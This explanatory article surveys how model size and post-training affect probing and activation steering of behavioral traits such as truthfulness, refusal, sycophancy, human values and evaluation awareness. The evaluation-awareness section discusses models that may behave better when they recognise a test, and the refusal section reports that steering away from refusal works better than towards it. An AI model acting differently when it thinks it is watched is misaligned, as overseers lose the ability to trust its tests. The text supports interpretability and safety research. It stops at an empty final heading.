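# How model size and post-training change the reading and steering of behavioral traits inside language models

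## What does it mean to read or steer a trait inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers track what the model is about to do, such as refuse a request, flatter the user, state something false, or treat the conversation as a test. Tendencies like these are called behavioral traits. When a trait corresponds to a direction in the activations, researchers can read the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along that direction. They can also steer the model by pushing the activations along it, which may change the model's behavior.

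Reading and steering both matter for AI safety. A developer could check a model for dishonesty without relying on its answers, or reduce the dishonesty without retraining the model. But much of the published work uses open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is unclear whether the same methods would work on models that are ten times larger or trained for longer.

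### The residual stream and the stages of training

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the stack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

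Each layer adds its output to a shared vector that is passed to later layers, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 16 reaches the later layers just as the output of layer 15 does. Rotating the whole space of these vectors, together with the weights that connect to it, would not change the model's behavior. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for directions instead.

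A base model has been pre-trained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant, so it continues documents. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model, which papers also call an instruct or instruction-tuned model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, a gambling law and facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

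Post-training usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce whole answers that the reward model scores higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass a program's check, mainly in mathematics, code and reasoning. Developers combine these methods differently. For example, OLMo-3-7B, the open model studied in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

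### A hypothesis with exceptions

The idea that a trait has a direction inside a model is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, because some features are multi-dimensional. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Several models also place numbers along a spiral. The weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it.

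Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim that a model represents a feature linearly has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature are stated. The definition can greatly affect the result. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of a model that plays the board game Othello distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours".

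Studies of a limited set of models provide decent evidence of useful directions for behavioral traits. The survey lists studies that report such directions for honesty in Llama 2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

### Finding a direction, reading it and pushing on it

The simplest way to find a trait direction is the difference in means. Collect activations from text that shows the trait and from text that does not, average each group, and subtract:

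v = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. Three flattering answers give the activations (5, 6), (6, 4) and (4, 5), which average to (5, 5). Three frank answers give (2, 1), (3, 0) and (1, 2), which average to (2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the trait direction, v = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the same direction at length 1 is w = (0.6, 0.8).

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts the trait from the activations. Here it scores an activation h by multiplying each coordinate by the matching coordinate of w and adding the results, written w·h. The flattering answers score 7.8, 6.8 and 6.4, and the frank ones score 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2. The cut-off is 4.5, halfway between the two averages. A new answer with activation (4, 3) scores 4.8, just above the cut-off, so the probe labels it flattering.

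The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for these six answers and 0.5 for a probe that does no better than guessing. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) builds probes for true and false statements from the difference in means. Many other studies fit the probe's weights by logistic regression, which can tilt the probe's direction away from the difference in means to cancel out an unrelated feature.

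Steering adds the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, and the dose c is the length of the added vector as a share of the activation's length. The new answer (4, 3) has length 5. At a dose of 0.5, steering adds 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2.0), which gives (5.5, 5.0). The probe score rises from 4.8 to 7.3, well inside the flattering group. A dose of −0.5 gives (2.5, 1.0) and a score of 2.3, which falls among the frank answers.

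*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this formula. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a close variant that replaces the length of the individual activation with the average length at that layer. Other papers multiply v by a raw coefficient, which is hard to compare across models because the typical length of an activation varies. The operating point is the combination of layer and dose.

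The arithmetic guarantees a higher probe score, but whether the next answer is more flattering depends on how the later layers process the altered vector.

### The persona-vector procedure

Real traits need many more than six answers, and someone has to produce and sort them. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this in *Persona Vectors* (2025), starting from nothing more than a description of the trait in plain language. Many later studies of traits reuse their procedure, which Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out in *PERSONA*:

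1. A strong language model takes the description and writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The same model writes forty questions likely to bring the trait out, half for building the vector and half for testing it, along with a scoring rubric.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
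3. Another language model, the judge, scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard those that fail. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen and colleagues here, keeps an answer only if it scores at least 50 for the trait and at least 50 for coherence.
4. For each remaining answer, the researchers average the residual stream over the answer's tokens, layer by layer.
5. They average these vectors within each group and subtract one mean from the other. This leaves one vector per layer, and they keep the layer where steering works best.

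The filter matters because a model sometimes ignores an instruction to be cruel, and its polite answer would otherwise count as an example of cruelty. The procedure depends heavily on the judge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked theirs against people, who agreed with it on 91% of paired answers. That test was easy, since each pair contained one answer scoring below 20 and one scoring above 70.

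Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied a version of this to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas, each with five altruistic and five selfish instructions, and built the vector from the answers that passed the filter. The model then played a game in which it received $100 and decided how much to give away. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with steering.

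The same vector can serve as a probe. According to Lambert, projecting the activation at the last token of the prompt onto a persona vector predicts how strongly the model's upcoming answer will show the trait.

### Three meanings of "linearly accessible"

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing a feature linearly from being able to access it linearly. Access can mean that a probe decodes the trait from the activations, that adding the trait's direction to the activations changes behavior, or, more strictly, that this change is specific to the trait and leaves the text coherent.

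Decoding a trait does not guarantee control over it. Suppose the second coordinate in the two-dimensional example tracks answer length, and the flattering answers in the sample happened to be long. That coordinate alone separates the groups perfectly (6, 4 and 5 against 1, 0 and 2), so a probe that uses only that coordinate has an AUROC of 1. But if the later layers produce flattery from the first coordinate only, adding to the second will at best make the answers longer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present in the activations but has no causal connection to the output.

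This happens in real models too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones did. This is one probe on one narrow task, and deleting features differs from steering by adding a vector, but the result shows that much of what a probe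 relies on can have little effect on the model's answer.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, provides a more direct test. The researchers took a direction from a probe that predicts which type of behavior a model will show, and added it at a range of strengths. For one type, this changed none of 726 cases and did no better than random directions. Another type shifted in 14 of 57 cases when they pushed hard along eight directions at once, so a behavior that doesn't respond to a single direction may still be steerable.

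A method that detects a concept well may not be competitive at steering. In Wu, Arora and colleagues' *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark on two Gemma 2 models, difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but writing an instruction in the prompt beat every other method at steering. Reading and steering are still related. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 datasets of assistant behavior and found that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction.

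Steering can also change a model's behavior without controlling it well. In one example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, a steered answer begins as advice on influencing people and drifts into a story about a shooting. It scores 91 out of 100 for evil and 19 for coherence. Under strong steering, the Qwen model in the games study sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Steering can also change what a model says more than what it does. When Sun and Zhang had the model offer compensation for a past wrong, strong steering towards altruism tripled the judge's rating but raised the amount offered by only half.

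Researchers therefore need controls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their persona vectors with random vectors of equal length, and with vectors built from the same answers after shuffling the labels. The real vectors moved the trait score 3 to 10 times as far, so the effect depends on a vector's direction and not only its length. Sadeghi and Becker measure side effects by how much steering changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compare directions only when their side effects are equal. The usable window is the range of doses strong enough to change behavior but weak enough to leave the text coherent, and it may be wide, narrow or absent.

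### Comparing sizes and comparing stages of training

Comparing small models with large ones, and base models with the chat models developers make from them, can show whether traits become easier or harder to read and steer. Each comparison needs separate answers for reading and steering. Each also needs separate answers for behavioral traits and plain topics, such as whether a text is about sport, because many studies test only topics.

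The comparison of base and chat models is the better controlled of the two, since both have the same architecture, size and pre-training. But base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to replace the instruction with a description of a character called Alex and ask the model to continue a sentence about what Alex would do. The base and chat vectors for the same trait can therefore come from quite different text, and some of the difference between them may be due to the prompts.

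The effect of size is harder to isolate because most studies compare whichever models developers have released, and those differ in more than parameter count. Even within one family, a developer may train each size on a different amount of data, train the small models on the outputs of a large one, or change the post-training. Differences across families can be much larger. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of an activation coordinate, within one class of text, was about 0.01 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model with 12 billion. The extra 4 billion parameters can hardly explain a difference that large. Lee and colleagues also warn that support for linear representation in one model does not guarantee it in another with different training data or architecture. If a larger model is easier to read or harder to steer, the reason may therefore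 be its size or any of these other differences.

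## Are traits easier to read in larger models?

Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. Marks and Tegmark did this with LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using short statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The truth of a statement is a property of the text, not a behavioral trait, but a probe for lying would probably depend on it.

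One study plotted the activations of models of three sizes on true and false statements, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Half of the statements had the form "x is larger than y" and half "x is smaller than y". In the 7B model, the points grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two forms. A feature like "the first number is bigger" would produce this pattern, since a bigger first number makes a "larger" statement true and a "smaller" statement false. The 70B model was the only one in which a single direction separated true from false for both forms.

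Marks and Tegmark concluded that small models represent surface features of a text, while large ones linearly represent more abstract concepts, potentially including truth. Their probes support this. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Nor were the probes just detecting likely text. When the researchers trained probes on likely and unlikely text instead, these did worse than chance on some datasets where the likely ending is the false one. ("France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in".)

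The evidence comes from three models in one family and does not separate truth from common belief. Steering improved less consistently with model size than reading did. When the models processed false Spanish statements, adding the difference in means between true and false number comparisons moved the 13B model 26% of the way to the answer it gives for true statements, and the 70B model 66% of the way. With a direction from statements about cities, the effect fell from 77% in the 13B model to 58% in the 70B model.

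### Why size might help

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the training text, where false statements tend to cluster. In a set of 2,913 news articles, about 2.1% of the events that annotators could judge with certainty were false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the following text better if it assigns a higher probability to another.

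To study this, they built a toy world in which each training example contains two facts, such as France's capital and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of example it is reading can predict the second answer better. With many possible answers, the saving approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

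bits per example. That is 1 bit when half of the examples are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are, so even rare falsehoods leave some incentive to track truth. In a transformer with one layer, the truth direction then arises as follows:

1. The model memorizes the facts. On reading "the capital of France", it writes the expected answer, "Paris", into the residual stream.
2. The answer that actually appears in the text writes a similar pattern with the opposite sign. If the two match, they cancel. If they don't, both remain, which makes the vector longer.
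3. Layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, rescales the vector to a fixed length. A longer vector shrinks more, so the components that true and false examples share end up smaller after a false statement.
4. A linear probe can read this difference. The model uses it too, by betting heavily on the memorized answer after a true statement and spreading its bets after a false one.

If every connection in the toy model has strength 1, the squared length of the vector is 2 after a true statement and 3 after a false one. Rescaling therefore changes a component that equals 1 in both cases to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after a true statement and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 after a false one, and a cut-off between those values separates the two. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without the rescaling, no linear probe can separate true from false statements in this toy model.

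The model learns the truth direction well after it learns the facts. In a version with 99% true examples, the toy model memorized the facts within 1,000 training batches, but the truth direction emerged after about 7,500. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, learns in the same order, but more slowly. After 3,000 steps, it completed 24% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the surrounding statements were true had an AUROC of 0.59. The figures were 66% and 0.75 after 20,000 steps, and 88% and 0.83 at the end of training. But the researchers found no sign that normalization creates the direction in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore seems to predict the order of learning in Pythia better than it predicts the mechanism.

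This study varied training time but not model size. Any link to size has to depend on memorization, since larger models generally memorize more facts and a model can only check a statement against facts it has stored. Width alone made little difference in the toy experiments, where the truth direction appeared at every width tested except the smallest, 32.

A separate argument for width is that a wider residual stream has more room for directions that barely overlap. For two random directions of length 1 in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first lies along a coordinate axis. Their cosine is then the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. This is 0.016 at a width of 4,096 and 0.011 at 8,192.

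Such small overlaps matter because many features are active at once. If 100 unrelated features are active with equal strength, their overlaps with a probe's direction add up to noise of about √(100/d), or 16% of one feature's strength at a width of 4,096 and 11% at 8,192. The number of nearly separate directions grows much faster than this noise shrinks. If no two directions may have a cosine above 0.1, a standard bound guarantees room for about 28,000 directions at a width of 4,096 and about 780 million at 8,192. These estimates assume random directions. In a trained model, related features may overlap far more, and a larger model may fill the extra room with more features.

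### Facts and width in small models

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) provides data from 14 models with at most about 3 billion parameters, which allow a rough test of both explanations. Vicidomini counted how many of 200 factual prompts each model completed correctly, then trained a probe on 250 pairs of true and false statements from the same dataset. The table shows eight of the models.

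| Model | Width | Facts completed | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 28% | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 32% | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 38% | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 2,048 | 32% | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 36% | 0.831 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 42% | 0.903 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,048 | 33% | 0.644 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 38% | 0.759 |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, truth is easier to read in the larger models. But the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which has the same size and width as Qwen2.5-3B, scores almost the same as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both the Coder model and the 1.5B model complete about the same share of facts, which fits the explanation that larger models have memorized more facts better than the explanation that they have more room. A comparison within one model also fits it better. The probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.989 on 45 pairs of very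 common facts and 0.854 on the harder dataset. That difference is larger than the one between the 0.5B and 3B models, although the two sets of statements also differ in ways other than difficulty.

Width explains little of the variation in scores. Four models in the table have a width of 2,048, and their scores range from 0.644 to 0.882. The share of facts a model completes doesn't fully explain the scores either, since OLMo 2 1B completes slightly more facts than Qwen2.5-1.5B but has a far worse probe. Vicidomini warns against comparing completion rates across model families, because a model may have learned a fact and still continue the sentence another way.

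### Human values from 1 to 31 billion parameters

Values such as conformity, achievement and concern for others are closer to behavioral traits than truth is. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the directions for these values inside language models have the same arrangement.

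They used 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart on the circle. For each value, they sampled 200 questions, each with one answer expressing the value and one neutral answer, and took the difference in means as its vector. They then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, computed the cosine between every pair, and compared the 190 results with the cosines expected from the values' positions on the circle. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs fall in exactly the expected order.

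Among the Gemma models, the correlation was 0.13 at 1 billion parameters, 0.30 at 4 billion, 0.41 at 12 billion and 0.38 at 31 billion. It stopped rising after 12B, but the 31B model belongs to a newer generation, Gemma 4, while the others are Gemma 3. The small drop may also be noise, since repeating the procedure on Qwen3.5-9B with new questions changed its correlation by a similar amount, from 0.46 to 0.44. A simpler measure, how much more similar related values are than opposed ones, was already flat from 4B upward (0.30, 0.27 and 0.29).

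Size also helps within the Qwen families. In Qwen3.5, the correlation rises from 0.25 at 0.8B parameters to 0.46 at 9B. In Qwen2.5, it rises from 0.24 at 7B to 0.31 at 14B and 0.33 at 32B, so the gains shrink there as well. Model generation matters at least as much as size, since Qwen3.5-2B matches the correlation of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 16 times as many parameters.

These correlations measure how closely the arrangement of the 20 directions matches Schwartz's circle, so a probe could separate each value perfectly from neutral text even if the correlation were low. The result also depends on how researchers find the directions. The match improves with model size when the directions come from contrasting activations. Average activations for each value, with no neutral answers subtracted, gave correlations between 0.14 and 0.22 in the Qwen models and no steady trend with size. Directions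 trained to change the model's answers showed no reliable trend either.

### The dispute over evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so developers would like to read this recognition and perhaps steer against it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe for test recognition in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 203 multiple-choice questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and took the difference in mean activations at the answer letter as the probe's direction at each layer. They scored a new prompt by averaging its projection onto this direction over all tokens.

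On a standard set of 400 prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at its best layer. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, and a probe built from yes and no answers without the questions gave 0.682. A score therefore needs to be well above 0.682, not just above 0.5, to suggest that the probe detects anything specific to testing.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this probe to chat models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that the signal follows a power law:

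score = a · Nᵇ

N is the number of parameters, and the score is the distance between the best layer's AUROC and 0.5. The main analysis covers Gemma 3 at five sizes, Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 at two sizes each, and one GPT-OSS model. The paper suggests the law could be used to forecast the awareness of larger models.

The published results are too limited for that. The paper gives no values for a and b and no measure of fit, only a plot with a smoothed trend line. The score cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must stop holding at some size. The score also treats an AUROC of 0.2 like one of 0.8, so a probe pointing the wrong way still counts as evidence of awareness. Prompt format also affects the score. GPT-OSS-20B scored much lower when the researchers replaced its default chat template.

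*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same questions and the same 400 prompts on 11 models from three families. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. Depth in the table runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
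|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 51% |
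| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 52% |

As model size increases, the signal in Qwen rises, falls and then partly recovers. In Gemma it declines, and the best probe for the 27B model does no better than prompt length did in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so chance could easily explain the gap between Qwen 14B and 32B. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop of 0.10 between Qwen 3B and 7B or the decline of 0.17 in Gemma.

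Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, has the highest score. Its probe scores higher than the one for Nguyen and colleagues' 70B model, yet its answers are close to guesswork when it is asked directly, and only 60% of them were usable. It is doubtful that this probe measures awareness. The direction comes from answer letters, while the scores average over whole prompts, and Manek cautions that the sign of a score therefore has no fixed meaning. The probe detects some difference between two sets of prompts, but that difference may not be a sense of being tested.

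In Qwen and Gemma, the best layer also shifts with model size, from near the end in most of the smaller models to much earlier in the largest ones. Chaudhary and colleagues also saw an early peak in Gemma 3 27B, at layer 3. Manek tentatively suggests that small models detect tests from local cues that become separable only after much processing, while large models encode the context more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers.

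Qwen 14B's AUROC of 0.754 at a depth of 0.021 suggests that the two sets of prompts use different words, not that the model has recognized a test. The model has 48 layers, so this depth is layer 1, and Manek records the residual stream as it enters each layer. On that numbering, no information has yet passed between tokens, so the average over a prompt can depend only on which tokens the prompt contains. The probe's direction also can reflect little beyond the difference between the letters A and B.

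The two scaling studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Qwen 2.5 is the only model family in both, and neither study found a steady rise with size there. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because of its unusual pattern and reports that its training data included questions from mathematics benchmarks. Leaving it out made the trend look more general than it was. Manek checked samples of 50 and 100 test prompts and found no sign that Qwen had memorized them, though its training data may have included plenty of other text about AI testing.

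Manek's results are enough to reject a universal power law, because they include a well-sampled family that doesn't follow it. They don't show whether the signal rises in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1, which Manek did not test, or what happens above 32 billion parameters. The 2025 study includes models of up to 70 billion parameters, but Gemma 3 is the only family in it with enough sizes to show a trend. Both studies choose the best layer using the same prompts they use for the final score, which slightly favors larger models because they usually have more layers to choose from. A better test would choose the layer on separate prompts and match the vocabulary of the test prompts to that of the ordinary ones.

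## Are larger models harder to steer?

In several model families, larger models carry a clearer signal for truth or human values, at least up to a point, but published results conflict on whether they are also easier to steer. Refusal seems harder to steer in larger Llama 2 models, and larger Gemma 3 models are harder to steer into giving a false answer. But simple concepts seem easier to steer in larger Pythia models. The studies used different steering strengths, layers, and definitions of success, and these choices can create or hide a trend with size.

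### Refusal and truthfulness in Llama models

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each test question paired a harmful request with two possible answers, a refusal and the start of a helpful reply. The researchers built a refusal vector at each layer from the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer. They then added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of choosing the refusal changed.

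The largest shift at any layer was smaller in the larger models. Ali and colleagues summarized the decline with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect. The curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline occurs between 7B and 13B. Because the curve has three adjustable numbers, it could fit almost any three points that fall and level off, which leaves no data to test it. It also breaks down for small models, giving 1.66 at 1B even though a probability cannot change by more than 1.

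Ali and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the network, which leaves roughly 19 layers after that point in the 7B model and 48 in the 70B model. At every size, steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it. They attribute this to RLHF, which may already have moved the chat models close to maximum refusal. If so, steering towards refusal would have less effect on a larger model that already refuses more often, even if the vector were just as powerful.

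The choice of score can matter a lot in work on truthfulness. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) steered LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters towards true answers. Their method uses several vectors and steers more strongly when a probe rates the current activation as less truthful. They report that activation steering does not scale well beyond 7 billion parameters, because larger models more often give answers like "I have no comments", which are true but useless.

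Steering still helped at larger sizes when the prompt included a few example questions and answers. It raised the share of true answers by 11 percentage points at 7B and by 13 to 16 points at 13B, 33B and 65B. On a score that also requires answers to be informative, the gains were 7.1 points at 7B, 2.6 at 13B, 6.8 at 33B and 1.6 at 65B. The larger models were therefore slightly easier to steer by the first score but mostly harder by the second.

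### Pushing Gemma 3 into a false answer

A steering vector can change a model's answer and ruin its text at the same time. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that measured both effects. The author had the AI model Claude ask Gemma 3 models of different sizes "What type of bird is a caracara?" (the correct answer is a falcon) while steering them towards "owl". The vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence saying that the caracara is one or the other. At each steering strength, Claude recorded how often the answers contained "owl" and how badly the model did on five simple Python problems. The usable window was the range of strengths at which the model gave the wrong answer but could still write code.

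The window was smaller in larger models, and the largest models had none, because they became incoherent before they said "owl". The author then tried two more questions on the three smaller models, using a vector from Canberra to Sydney for one and from Mercury to Venus for the other. The window again shrank with size.

The test covered a range of steering strengths in each model and compared the effect with the damage, so a poorly chosen strength is less likely to explain this trend than it is to explain the Llama 2 result. But each vector came from a single pair of words, and five coding problems give only a rough measure of damage.

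The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and more redundantly, which makes it hard for a single vector to override a known fact. A vague belief, such as the suspicion that a conversation is a test, may be easier to change. One reader replied that using a single vector is the simplest version of steering and that larger models might only need better vectors. The author agreed that better methods were worth testing, but said that safety would then depend on someone continuing to find them.

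Another reader wondered whether Google's safety training had made the Gemma models resistant to steering. The author thought Google was unlikely to have interfered deliberately, since it releases these models for research. A third reader had seen no clear barrier to steering in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, using a method that works through weights instead of activations. The post also cites Llama 3.3 70B's recovery from steering as a sign that resistance already exists.

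### Concepts that become accessible in Pythia

The case that steering gets easier comes from Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, who wanted to predict whether a vector would work before trying it. At its last step, a transformer normalizes the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A technique called the logit lens applies this last step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. Billa defines linear accessibility at layer ℓ as

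A(ℓ) = (prompts whose correct next token has the highest score at layer ℓ) / (all prompts)

Billa built 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Billa steered the models by adding the difference between the mean activations for prompts with each answer, then measured how much the probability of the target word rose. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between a concept's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91.

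The reason is that the output step is roughly linear, so adding a steering vector to an activation changes the scores by about what the vector would score if passed through that step alone. Steering therefore raises the target word's probability if the vector alone gives that word a high score. In Gemma 2 2B, the continent vector ranked its target word third out of about 256,000 tokens, and steering raised the word's probability by 0.20. The vector for odd and even numbers ranked its target below 13,000th place and raised its probability by only 0.006.

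Trained probes classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering had no effect, so their accuracy did not predict where steering would work.

Some of the high correlation comes from concepts that are inaccessible and also fail to steer. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation drops to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B.

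Billa then repeated the analysis on five sizes of Pythia, using the 23 concepts whose answers are single tokens in that family.

| Pythia model | Mean accessibility | Concepts above 0.1 | Mean rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

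Billa counts a concept as steerable if its accessibility score is above 0.1, regardless of the measured effect of steering, and reports that the number of such concepts grows from 5 to 9. The measured effect more than triples between the 160M and 410M models and shows no net gain after that, so steering works as well on the 410M model as on the one 17 times its size.

Accessibility may rise with model size mostly because larger models know more answers, so more concepts cross the threshold. In Gemma 2 2B, the correct word had the highest score on 47 to 95% of the prompts the model answered correctly, depending on prompt type, but on at most 17% of those it got wrong.

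### One vector, two doses

Neither Ali and colleagues nor Billa controlled for how strongly each model was steered. Each model received a vector whose length matched the differences between its own activations, and a vector scaled this way can have a much stronger effect in one model than in another.

Suppose the vector for some trait has a length of 10.8 in two models, and the residual stream has a typical length of 90 in model A and 40 in model B. Adding the vector without rescaling it gives a dose of 10.8/90 = 0.12 in A and 10.8/40 = 0.27 in B. If both models have the same usable window of doses, from 0.20 to 0.35, the vector is too weak in A but works in B, so B looks easier to steer.

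A researcher who doubles the vector will reach the opposite conclusion. The doses become 0.24 and 0.54, so A now shows the trait and B produces nonsense. If A is the larger model, steering appears to get harder with size in the first experiment and easier in the second, although the two models respond identically to equal doses. To give both a dose of 0.25, the researcher would multiply the original vector by 2.08 in A and by 0.93 in B.

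Real differences can be much larger, as Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of Llama and Gemma showed.

### An audit of 17 models

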